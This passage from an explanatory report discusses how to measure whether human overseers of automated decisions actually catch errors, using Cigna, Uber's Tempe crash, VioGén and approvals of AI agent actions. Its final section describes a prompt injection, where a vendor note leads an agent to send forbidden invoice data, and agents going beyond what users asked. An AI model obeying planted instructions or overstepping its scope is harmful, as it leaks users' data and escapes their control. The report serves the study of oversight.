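The interviewer should ask whether a reviewer has ever confirmed a flag she believed was wrong. If she has, she had the information to override it but something else stopped her, and she can probably say whether it was the software, her manager, her target or a lack of time. If several reviewers can describe such flags, the office has a problem with authority or time, whatever its override rate. If none can, and they seem to be speaking freely, the office should first look at what information their screens show.

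## Working out whether the overseer has enough time

A reviewer who can open the claimant's file and make a binding override also needs enough time to do both. This is often easy to check, because an office can usually do the arithmetic before anyone starts work. The calculation for reviewers working through a queue differs from the one for a person watching a machine in motion.

### Minutes per case

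In the example office, five reviewers working six hours each have 1,800 minutes a day, or three minutes for each of the 600 flags. The office then has to find out how long a proper reading takes. It would do better to take a few reviewers off the queue and time them on a sample of files than to rely on its click logs, which record how fast people go when hundreds of flags are waiting.

Suppose a proper reading takes nine minutes. The office's five reviewers can then read 200 files a day, and it would have to hire ten more to read all 600. If the five reviewers pick their 200 files at random, they will catch only about ten of the day's 30 wrong flags, even if they never miss an error in a file they read. They could instead spend three minutes on every file, but then whether they catch an error depends on whether the important letter is at the front or the back of the file.

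Fifteen reviewers is a slight underestimate. If every override needs a ten-minute form, correcting 30 wrong flags takes another 300 minutes, and the office needs a sixteenth reviewer. Reviewers also have less time per flag in busy hours than the average suggests. If 300 flags arrive in the last hour before the payment run, the five reviewers have only one minute for each flag.

A manager might object that experienced reviewers don't need nine minutes. That may be true, but then the timed sample should show it.

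### Cigna's PxDx

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to flag claims for tests or treatments that it doesn't list for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then sign the denials in batches. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed internal records showing that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Together, the doctors spent about 100 hours on these claims.

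One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had worked on nothing else for eight hours a day over 40 days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. At five minutes a claim, reviewing them would have taken more than 30 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told reporters that reviewing every rejection manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

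Extra time alone would not have been enough because Cigna's doctors, according to former employees, never saw the patients' records. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and in one internal document Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal.

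Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it did not answer detailed questions about the figures. It also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so it affects who pays, not whether the patient receives care. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures.

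This defence has some merit. A doctor probably adds little to a check on whether two codes match, and Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims. But ProPublica notes that the two programmes' system doesn't reject claims on medical grounds. Van Terheyden's letter gave a medical reason and carried a doctor's signature, which implies that a doctor had considered his case.

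Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a federal judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go ahead, given that Cigna itself requires a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, though Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) adds that the plaintiffs could amend them. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August left two named plaintiffs in the case.

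Twelve days later, the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were still questioning its witnesses jointly with lawyers from a parallel suit in Connecticut. The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs begin arguing for class-action status on 29 October 2026. The trial date is 30 November 2027, so a verdict on how the doctors reviewed these claims is at least a year away.

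### Seconds before a crash

For a live system, the calculation starts with the time between the first sign of danger and the harm. It then subtracts the time the system takes to recognise the danger, any delay before it warns someone, and the time that person takes to react. The remaining time must be long enough for the person's action to work.

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, which Elish discusses, is unusually well documented. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs it from the car's data and camera footage.

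| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve onto a straight road | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | About to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
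| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't work out that she was walking into the car's path. It therefore took 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency. Uber had built in the further one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. If we allow the operator one second to react, which is quick for someone looking elsewhere, the calculation is

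5.6 − 4.4 − 1.0 − 1.0 = −0.8 seconds

An operator who relied on the alert would have reacted 0.8 seconds after the car hit the pedestrian. The car would then have taken another 2.1 seconds to stop, even with the brakes fully on. Removing the built-in delay would have given her only 0.2 seconds of braking before the impact.

An earlier alert, sent 3.8 seconds before impact when the software was switching between classifications, would have left the operator 2.8 seconds after the same reaction time, enough to stop. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over to a human in an unusual situation, since it may have no mechanism for doing so even when it registers high uncertainty. Uber's system had no such mechanism for uncertainty about classification. But an alert at every change of classification might sound so often that operators would learn to ignore it.

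The operator's job, however, was to watch the road, not to wait for an alert. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. From the end of the curve, for example, the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. So one operator had enough time to prevent this crash, but only if she hardly ever looked away.

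The backup driver spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers disputed this. They said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone.

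Uber's test division had made the operator's job harder. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two operators to one, who then had to log unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Cameras recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Uber had also disabled the car's own collision warning and emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with those systems on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

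The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors. WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019) quotes an Arizona prosecutor who found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors charged only the operator, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had the time and the controls to prevent the death. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and had hardly checked whether she was doing it.

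### Why attention fades

The NTSB describes the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means not monitoring an automated system closely enough. It reviewed research in settings from air traffic control to simulated factories, which found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times. After so many uneventful trips, most people would find it hard to keep expecting an emergency.

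Each reviewer in the example office gets about one wrong flag an hour. If engineers reduced the office's errors from 30 a day to three, each reviewer would get about three in a five-day week and would confirm nearly 200 correct flags between errors. She would still have an average of three minutes per flag, but she would probably spend less of that time looking for mistakes. The same might be true of someone who spends all day approving an AI agent's actions.

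Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from automation's mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Their error rates were around 55% even when they had the information to catch the error.

The call workers in Allegheny County did better, perhaps because they made each decision themselves instead of only watching. If so, an office can't expect the same alertness from reviewers who only confirm or reject the software's decisions.

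Fatigue reduces the available time further. After the crash, Uber limited its operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, although the NTSB found that fatigue played no part in the crash. If the example office's reviewers could concentrate for only four of their six hours, they would have two minutes per flag instead of three. The office would then need 23 reviewers to spend nine minutes on every file.

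### Losing the skill to oversee

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly. Operators learn to control an industrial plant by running it. They lose that practice once a machine takes over, but the designers still expect them to step in when the machine can't handle a situation. By then something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than before. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors will never have learned it.

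*The oversight paradox* applies this argument to AI and asks whether a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would still notice a strategic omission. It seems plausible that the lawyer would get worse at this, but the piece relies mainly on benchmark scores, which measure how fast AI is improving, not how fast lawyers are losing skill. The piece also acknowledges that Anthropic, whose data it uses to show which jobs are most exposed, declines to predict wholesale loss of skill.

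An office can measure the loss of skill among its own staff by repeating the timed sample every year, with the software's answers hidden. Reviewers who are losing skill will decide more claims wrongly or take longer over them. If a proper reading goes from nine minutes to twelve, the same five reviewers can read only 150 files a day. Recruits should take the test too, because they may never have decided a claim without the software.

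The design of the job also affects how people use their time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

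The workshop participants were happier when they could use what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, or when they could concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted clear responsibilities, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful role in the work and contact with other overseers. These are impressions from short workshops, so they are better evidence of what overseers find bearable than of which methods catch errors. For instance, some participants liked to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but the AI's worst mistakes may well have been in the others.

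## Measuring how many errors the overseer catches

Reviewers can have the right files, real authority and plenty of time, and still let most errors through. To check for this, an office has to measure two rates that an ordinary log of overrides doesn't contain: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects, and the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that she rejects.

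### Why override rates mislead

Each reviewer in the example office handles 600 flags in a five-day week, and about 30 of them are wrong. Suppose the office has now connected its scanning system to the reviewers' screens, so 24 of those 30 errors leave a visible sign. One reviewer reads her files and has a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 1%. A colleague rejects 3% of his flags at random to look busy.

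| In one week | Reviewer who reads | Reviewer who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Flags rejected | 18 | 18 |
| Errors corrected | 12 | 1 |
| Correct flags rejected | 6 | 17 |
| Wrong decisions remaining | 24 | 46 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 3%. The software alone would have made 30 wrong decisions, so the office would do better with no reviewer than with the one who guesses. Conscientious reviewers can also make decisions worse. *Human oversight of AI*, In-Mind's overview of the psychological research, notes that overseers sometimes introduce errors into AI outputs that were accurate or fair.

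The log does set an upper limit on the catch rate. A reviewer can't correct more errors than the flags she rejects, so her catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the system's error rate. Here that is 3% divided by 5%, or 60%. If she rejected only 0.5% of flags, she could catch no more than a tenth of the errors. A very low override rate, like that of the Polish job centres, can therefore show that reviewers miss most errors, but only if someone has established how often the system is wrong.

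The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation, which seems right. In its audit toolkit, *Human review*, the UK's ICO also expects organisations to log the reasons for each override, which would make random rejection harder to conceal. Better still, a colleague could re-examine a week's 18 rejections. At nine minutes each, this would take under three hours, and the colleague would find that 17 of the guesser's rejections were mistakes.

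Finding the errors a reviewer missed takes much longer. The reviewer who reads the files confirms about 582 flags a week, 18 of them wrong, so a colleague would have to spend nearly five hours re-reading about 32 files to find one miss. The EDPS adds that checking a sample afterwards finds errors only once the harm may have happened, and doesn't help people outside the sample.

### Spain's VioGén

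Police in most of Spain use software called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire with 35 indicators, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines how much police protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level but can't lower it.

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the risk level assigned by the software in 95% of cases, and concludes that VioGén is "in practice, an automated system with minimal and inconsistent human oversight". The EDPS cites the 95% as a finding of this audit, but it comes from a 2014 study, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also notes. The Spanish interior ministry has revised the questionnaire since then, and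 Eticas couldn't produce a newer figure because the ministry never gave it the system's data.

Even an up-to-date figure would not give the officers' catch rate, which also depends on how many scores were too low. Suppose officers raised 5% of scores. If those were exactly the scores that were too low, their catch rate would be 100%, but if 20% of scores were too low, it would be at most 25%. Eticas doesn't know what share of scores were too low. The records also can't contain corrections of scores that were too high, because officers aren't allowed to lower scores.

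Eticas looked for VioGén's errors in court records of women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019. Of the 126 women who had previously reported the man to the police, 71 had no protection order when they died. Eticas counts these as cases where VioGén wrongly predicted little or no risk, but acknowledges that the data also reflect judges' decisions. The count therefore measures how the whole system failed these women and doesn't show how many low scores an attentive officer would have raised.

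The same difficulty arises with individual cases. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) describes how police in Madrid accepted a "low risk" score from VioGén for Lobna Hemid in 2022 and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The Star also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. Hemid's death shows that her score was badly wrong, but judging the oversight requires knowing what the officers could have noticed that night. The ministry could investigate this by replaying old cases, as the benefits office did with its wrong flags.

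Eticas cites a 2020 observation that officers relied on the score even more when the pandemic increased their workload. This is more informative than the 95%, because a heavier workload presumably didn't make the software more accurate. The kinds of case may have changed during the lockdowns, but if they didn't, officers were probably letting more errors through.

### How to seed errors

An office that plants errors for an overseer to find knows how many it planted, so it can work out what share of them the overseer catches. Airports have long done this with Threat Image Projection (TIP), which inserts a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the weapon learns at once that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose results for the month fall below a set standard have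 to take remedial training.

Regulators suggest something similar for automated decisions, called "mystery shopping". The ICO lists it as an option. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a recurring exercise in which the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether assessors detect them. Neither regulator explains how to do this well, but the airports' experience offers some guidance.

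The example office should first choose realistic mistakes to plant. It can draw on past errors that it has already replayed, and on its list of possible failures. A batch of 60 should include 48 that leave a sign on the screen and 12 that don't, the same mix as among real errors. If the office plants only obvious mistakes, it will overestimate what reviewers catch. Airports have had trouble making the threat images they insert into baggage X-rays realistic. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that screeners found visible artefacts in 24% of a representative sample of these images and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. Recognising a badly inserted picture of a gun doesn't show that a screener would find a real one.

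The office then has to hide the seeded claims among the others by giving them ordinary names and reference numbers and having them arrive at random times of day. As few people as possible should know which claims are seeded. Staff should know that the office seeds errors, but not when.

The number of errors the office plants at once also matters. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and became less willing to report anything. If the office adds two seeded errors to a reviewer's usual 120 flags, the share of wrong flags rises from 5% to between 6% and 7%. Adding twenty would raise it to nearly 19%, which would probably make her more alert than on a normal day.

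Extra alertness distorts the result of a one-off test, but it is a benefit if errors are seeded permanently. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes such a benefit from planted targets and reports experiments on whether it extends to targets that look different from the planted ones. The question matters for the example office because its next faulty software update may produce mistakes that nobody has thought to seed.

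Next, the office has to protect real people from the test. A missed error must never stop somebody's money, so the office should invent the claimants and make the payments system discard any instruction about them. If a reviewer phones one of these claimants, a colleague who knows about the test has to answer. The office must also keep the invented claims out of its statistics and out of any data it uses to improve the software. The test still affects real claimants slightly, because two extra files a day take about six minutes of the reviewer's attention.

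Finally, the reviewer should learn which errors she caught and which she missed, and be shown the telltale sign in each case. This may be the only feedback she gets on a flag she confirmed. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make assessors less inclined to question an algorithm openly. A manager who uses the first results to discipline people will probably learn less from later ones.

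### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the reviewer who reads her files catches 24 of 60 seeded errors. Her measured catch rate is 40%, but her true rate could be higher or lower. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests, runs from roughly 29% to 53%. The office therefore can't say that she is worse than a colleague who caught 30. At two seeded errors per working day, a test of this size takes six weeks.

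Pooling the five reviewers' results narrows the interval. If together they catch 120 of 300 different seeded errors, it runs from 35% to 46%, which is precise enough to judge the office's arrangements but not any one reviewer. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends combining results until there are enough to analyse, and allowing for what makes each image difficult, such as the angle of the weapon and what is lying on top of it.

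A perfect test score doesn't show that a reviewer catches every error. A reviewer who misses 5% of errors has almost a one in twenty chance of catching 60 in a row (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), so if she catches all 60 errors in a test, her miss rate could still be nearly 5%. To rule out a miss rate of 1% with the same 95% confidence, she would have to catch about 300 in a row. A test that long may be worthwhile where a single miss could kill someone, but probably not in a benefits office.

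There is good evidence that TIP results reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items. In a 2025 study listed by the Swiss research centre CASRA, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared screeners' TIP results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry such items through a checkpoint. Screeners who did better on TIP also tended to do better in the covert tests. About 100 TIP images per screener gave a reliability of at least 0.7, meaning that roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, but only if the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. Reviewers of benefits claims do a different job, so the right number of images for them may differ.

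### Telling skill from caution

A reviewer who rejects every flag has a perfect catch rate, so an office that rewards reviewers only for the errors they catch would encourage them to discount the AI's output too much. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), warn that measures against automation bias can have the same effect, and that the Act may give providers an incentive to encourage it.

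Signal detection theory can be used to analyze the catch rate and the false override rate together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to overseers, distinguishing sensitivity (how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs) from response bias (how readily she reports an error given the same evidence).

Imagine that each file arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong flags arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The reviewer rejects a flag if her suspicion passes some threshold. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out for people checking AI-assisted work, both can be calculated from the two rates:

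d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half of the curve lies below its centre. For the reviewer who reads her files, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(1%) is −2.33, so d′ is about 2.1. The guesser rejects 3% of wrong flags and 3% of correct ones, so his d′ is zero, even though his override rate is the same as hers.

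Her threshold is 1.3, where zero would be halfway between the two curves. Whether this is too cautious depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Under the override rule, if wrongful stops and wrongful payments are equally bad, she should reject a flag when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely if the flag is wrong as if it is correct. If a wrongful stop is four times as bad, a ratio of just under five is enough. With her present d′, she would then catch 61% of the errors and reject 3.7% of the correct flags. In a week, she would correct 18 errors instead of 12 and reject 21 correct flags instead of six. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would mistake her greater willingness to reject flags for greater skill.

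Better information can help the overseer both catch more errors and make fewer false overrides. If a clearer screen raised her d′ to 3 and she kept her false override rate at 1%, she would catch 75% of the errors.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on AI assistance, which often measures accuracy and agreement with the AI. Two designs can produce the same accuracy even if one changes how much evidence people demand before they decide. In the paper's comparison, this threshold shifted when the AI recommended an answer, but stayed about the same as without AI when the AI helped people examine hypotheses.

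These formulas can fail when the counts are small. A reviewer who wrongly rejects none of 20 correct flags has a false override rate of zero, which would make d′ infinite. The usual correction adds half to the count and one to the total, giving 0.5/21, or 2.4%. The bell curves are also a simplification. In the example office, six of the 30 errors look exactly like correct flags, so no reasonable change of threshold would catch them.

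### Frequent overrides that did not prevent discrimination

Some failures can't be tested by planting individual errors, because they only show up across many decisions. If an AI recommends a man over a woman for a job, it may be right in that case even if it unfairly favours men in general. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre therefore ran an experiment in 2023 that tested what happened over many decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published it in full in 2025 as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

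The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do a simple arithmetic task and decide how much borrowed money to return. They trained two kinds of AI model on the results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out both. Then 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

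Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without any AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. The generic AI led them to discriminate against women instead, and also disadvantaged Italians. Participants hardly deferred to either system. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

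The override rate was high, at the opposite extreme from VioGén's, but the overrides didn't cancel out the AI's bias. They partly followed participants' own preferences for one kind of applicant or another, so the override rate alone would have given a misleading impression of vigorous oversight.

The participants had little reason to override the generic AI for the sake of fairness, so the results don't show that they were incapable of correcting the bias. They earned more if the applicant they chose did well, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time than by using their own judgment. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 volunteers tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of what was fair. They also wanted better guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been correct.

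An office could run its own test for bias by creating pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's sex or nationality and giving the two files in each pair to different reviewers. If the final decisions consistently differ by sex or nationality, the reviewers are either not removing the software's bias or adding their own.

### Checklists and live tests

Many organisations will be tempted to show compliance with a checklist because it is cheaper than measuring how many errors their overseers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what such a checklist might contain under the EU's AI Act. An auditor could check that the overseer knows about her tendency to trust AI too much, has had adequate training and has a stop button. An office could pass all three checks even if its reviewers caught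 no errors.

A longer list wouldn't necessarily solve this. One could always add more about skills, working hours or job design, and Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. They also worry that an organisation will justify whatever it has already done as the best available option.

Live tests directly measure how many errors the overseer catches, but they raise three difficulties. The first is cost, because someone must design the study and interpret the results, ideally someone trained in psychology or a related field. In the example office, the cost seems manageable. If each seeded file takes half an hour to invent, 60 files take 30 hours, or one reviewer's working week. Testing someone who supervises a moving car would cost far more because it would require a simulator or a closed track.

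There may also be no agreed right answer. Benefits law usually settles whether a claimant is entitled to her money, but people define fairness in several ways that can't all hold at once. Under Langer, Baum and Schlicker's approach, the tester must choose a standard of fairness before counting anything as an error. That choice is partly political, and the office should make it openly before the test. Otherwise it may be tempted to pick the definition under which its reviewers do best.

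It is also unclear how often to repeat a test. Langer, Lazar and Baum mention software updates and changes of staff as possible triggers. A heavier workload should probably be another, given what happened with VioGén. If the office seeds mistakes continuously at a low rate, it doesn't have to guess when to retest, as long as it adds new kinds of mistake when the software changes.

A sensible compromise is to use the checklist first, because it can reveal basic problems, such as reviewers being unable to open the files, without a six-week test. Langer and colleagues suggest a live test if the checklist doesn't give clear enough results. For decisions that can seriously harm someone, an office should run a live test even if it passes every item on the checklist, since that is when it is most likely to be overconfident.

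The ICO's toolkit partly combines the two. It lists things to document, including a testing plan with a sampling method, a sample size, a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance, but it leaves the organisation to set the target. The example office could base its target on the harm it is willing to accept. If it will tolerate no more than six wrongful stops a day, reviewers must catch 24 of the 30 daily errors, or 80%. Only 24 leave a visible sign, so reviewers would have to catch every one of them. The office would know before running any test that it needs either better software or more phone calls to claimants.

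### Finding the cause of a failed test

The office can tell from a catch rate of 40% that something is wrong, but not what to fix. It can begin with the 36 seeded errors that the reviewer missed. Twelve of them had no sign on her screen, so she lacked the information to catch them. The other 24 were among the 48 errors she could have found.

The office can then give her fresh batches of 48 equally difficult errors, mixed with correct flags as usual, and change the conditions. The results here are invented:

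| Conditions | Errors caught out of 48 | What a large improvement would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary queue | 24 | |
| Her decisions are confidential and don't count towards her targets | 26 | She lacked real authority |
| She also has nine minutes for each file | 40 | She lacked time |
| The software's answer is also hidden | 41 | She was deferring to the software |

The main problem here is time. The increase from 24 to 26 could easily be chance, but the increase to 40 is far too big to be chance. Hiding the software's answer makes little further difference. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests regularly having assessors make a decision entirely without the algorithm, which would serve the same purpose.

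She may still be missing the other seven errors because she lacks skill. An experienced colleague can go through them with her and ask what she looked at and how she interpreted it. If she saw the hospital letter but didn't know that it excuses a missed deadline, she needs training in benefits law rather than AI.

A reviewer's catch rate can reflect attitude and effort as well as skill. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that people's attitudes to AI predicted how well they reviewed its outputs better than demographic factors did, and that sceptical people detected errors more reliably. A reviewer who trusts the software may stop reading early even with time to spare. The office could also offer the reviewer a bonus for each error she catches in one batch. If her catch rate jumps, she already had the skill but not enough reason to use it.

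Comparing reviewers also helps explain why errors are missed. If all five miss errors in the same files, the fault is probably in the screen, the training or the rules. If one reviewer misses errors that the other four catch under the same conditions, the office should look at her work and re-examine the claims she has already confirmed.

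## Checking people who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that is given a goal, such as reconciling a company's invoices, and pursues it by running commands, editing files or sending messages. People who supervise agents often have to judge a single step of unfinished work, whereas a benefits reviewer judges a finished decision. Before a step that could have consequences, many agents pause and send the user an approval request, which asks them to allow or deny the step. The user who answers it is an overseer, but is usually also the person who wants the job finished.

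### What the approver sees

Most approval requests in commercial products show one line of raw command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as the case where the user gets the least information. Even a short command can be hard to judge. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

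Sometimes a command is clear but doesn't reveal the problem. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the agent is about to send the data she prohibited.

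To spot this, she would need to see her original instruction, the exact action, and the source of the file's contents. Hossain and colleagues tested how much this information helps. They divided 80 volunteers among four displays and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the approver saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
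|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant earlier steps linked to the request | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Linking the facts seems to have helped too, but with 20 people per display, the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the actions they should have stopped.

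### Anthropic's trial

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger trial. Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In August 2026 it announced it would replace most of the agent's approval requests with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks actions and blocks those that look dangerous. In October it said it would make the same change in most of its Claude apps.

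Claude Code's users had been approving 97% of requests in ordinary use. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure has the same weakness as any override rate. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

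The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized, so the people who saw it late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early.

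Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It reports that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, and it wants people to leave its newer models running for hours. The trial also has limits unrelated to who ran it. The testers weren't protecting their own files, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Clearly dangerous commands are presumably the easiest kind for software to recognise. Anthropic also gives no false override rate for the trial.

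Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides some of the missing information, but for an earlier version. That version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), by other researchers, reports much worse results on a similar problem. The automated checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions that fell outside the user's request.

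Software can be good at detecting destructive commands and still be bad at working out what a particular user meant to allow. The user knows that better than anyone, which is the best reason to keep asking her to approve some actions.

People can also do much better than 13.6%. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, such as buying an airport lounge pass. But seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Like airport screeners, approvers probably catch a smaller share of problems when problems are rare. Anthropic's trial is closer to ordinary work in that respect, though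 most people would presumably be more careful with their own files.

### Why oversight of agents wears down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that both the design of agents and long use of them make people worse at overseeing them. An approver has to judge each step as an expert would, keep track of a plan that may change, and foresee each action's possible consequences, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Over months, the approver also loses the skill to judge the work, as Bainbridge warned plant operators would.

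They add that this could become a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If developers train the next version on those approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Approvers would then have even less reason to look closely.

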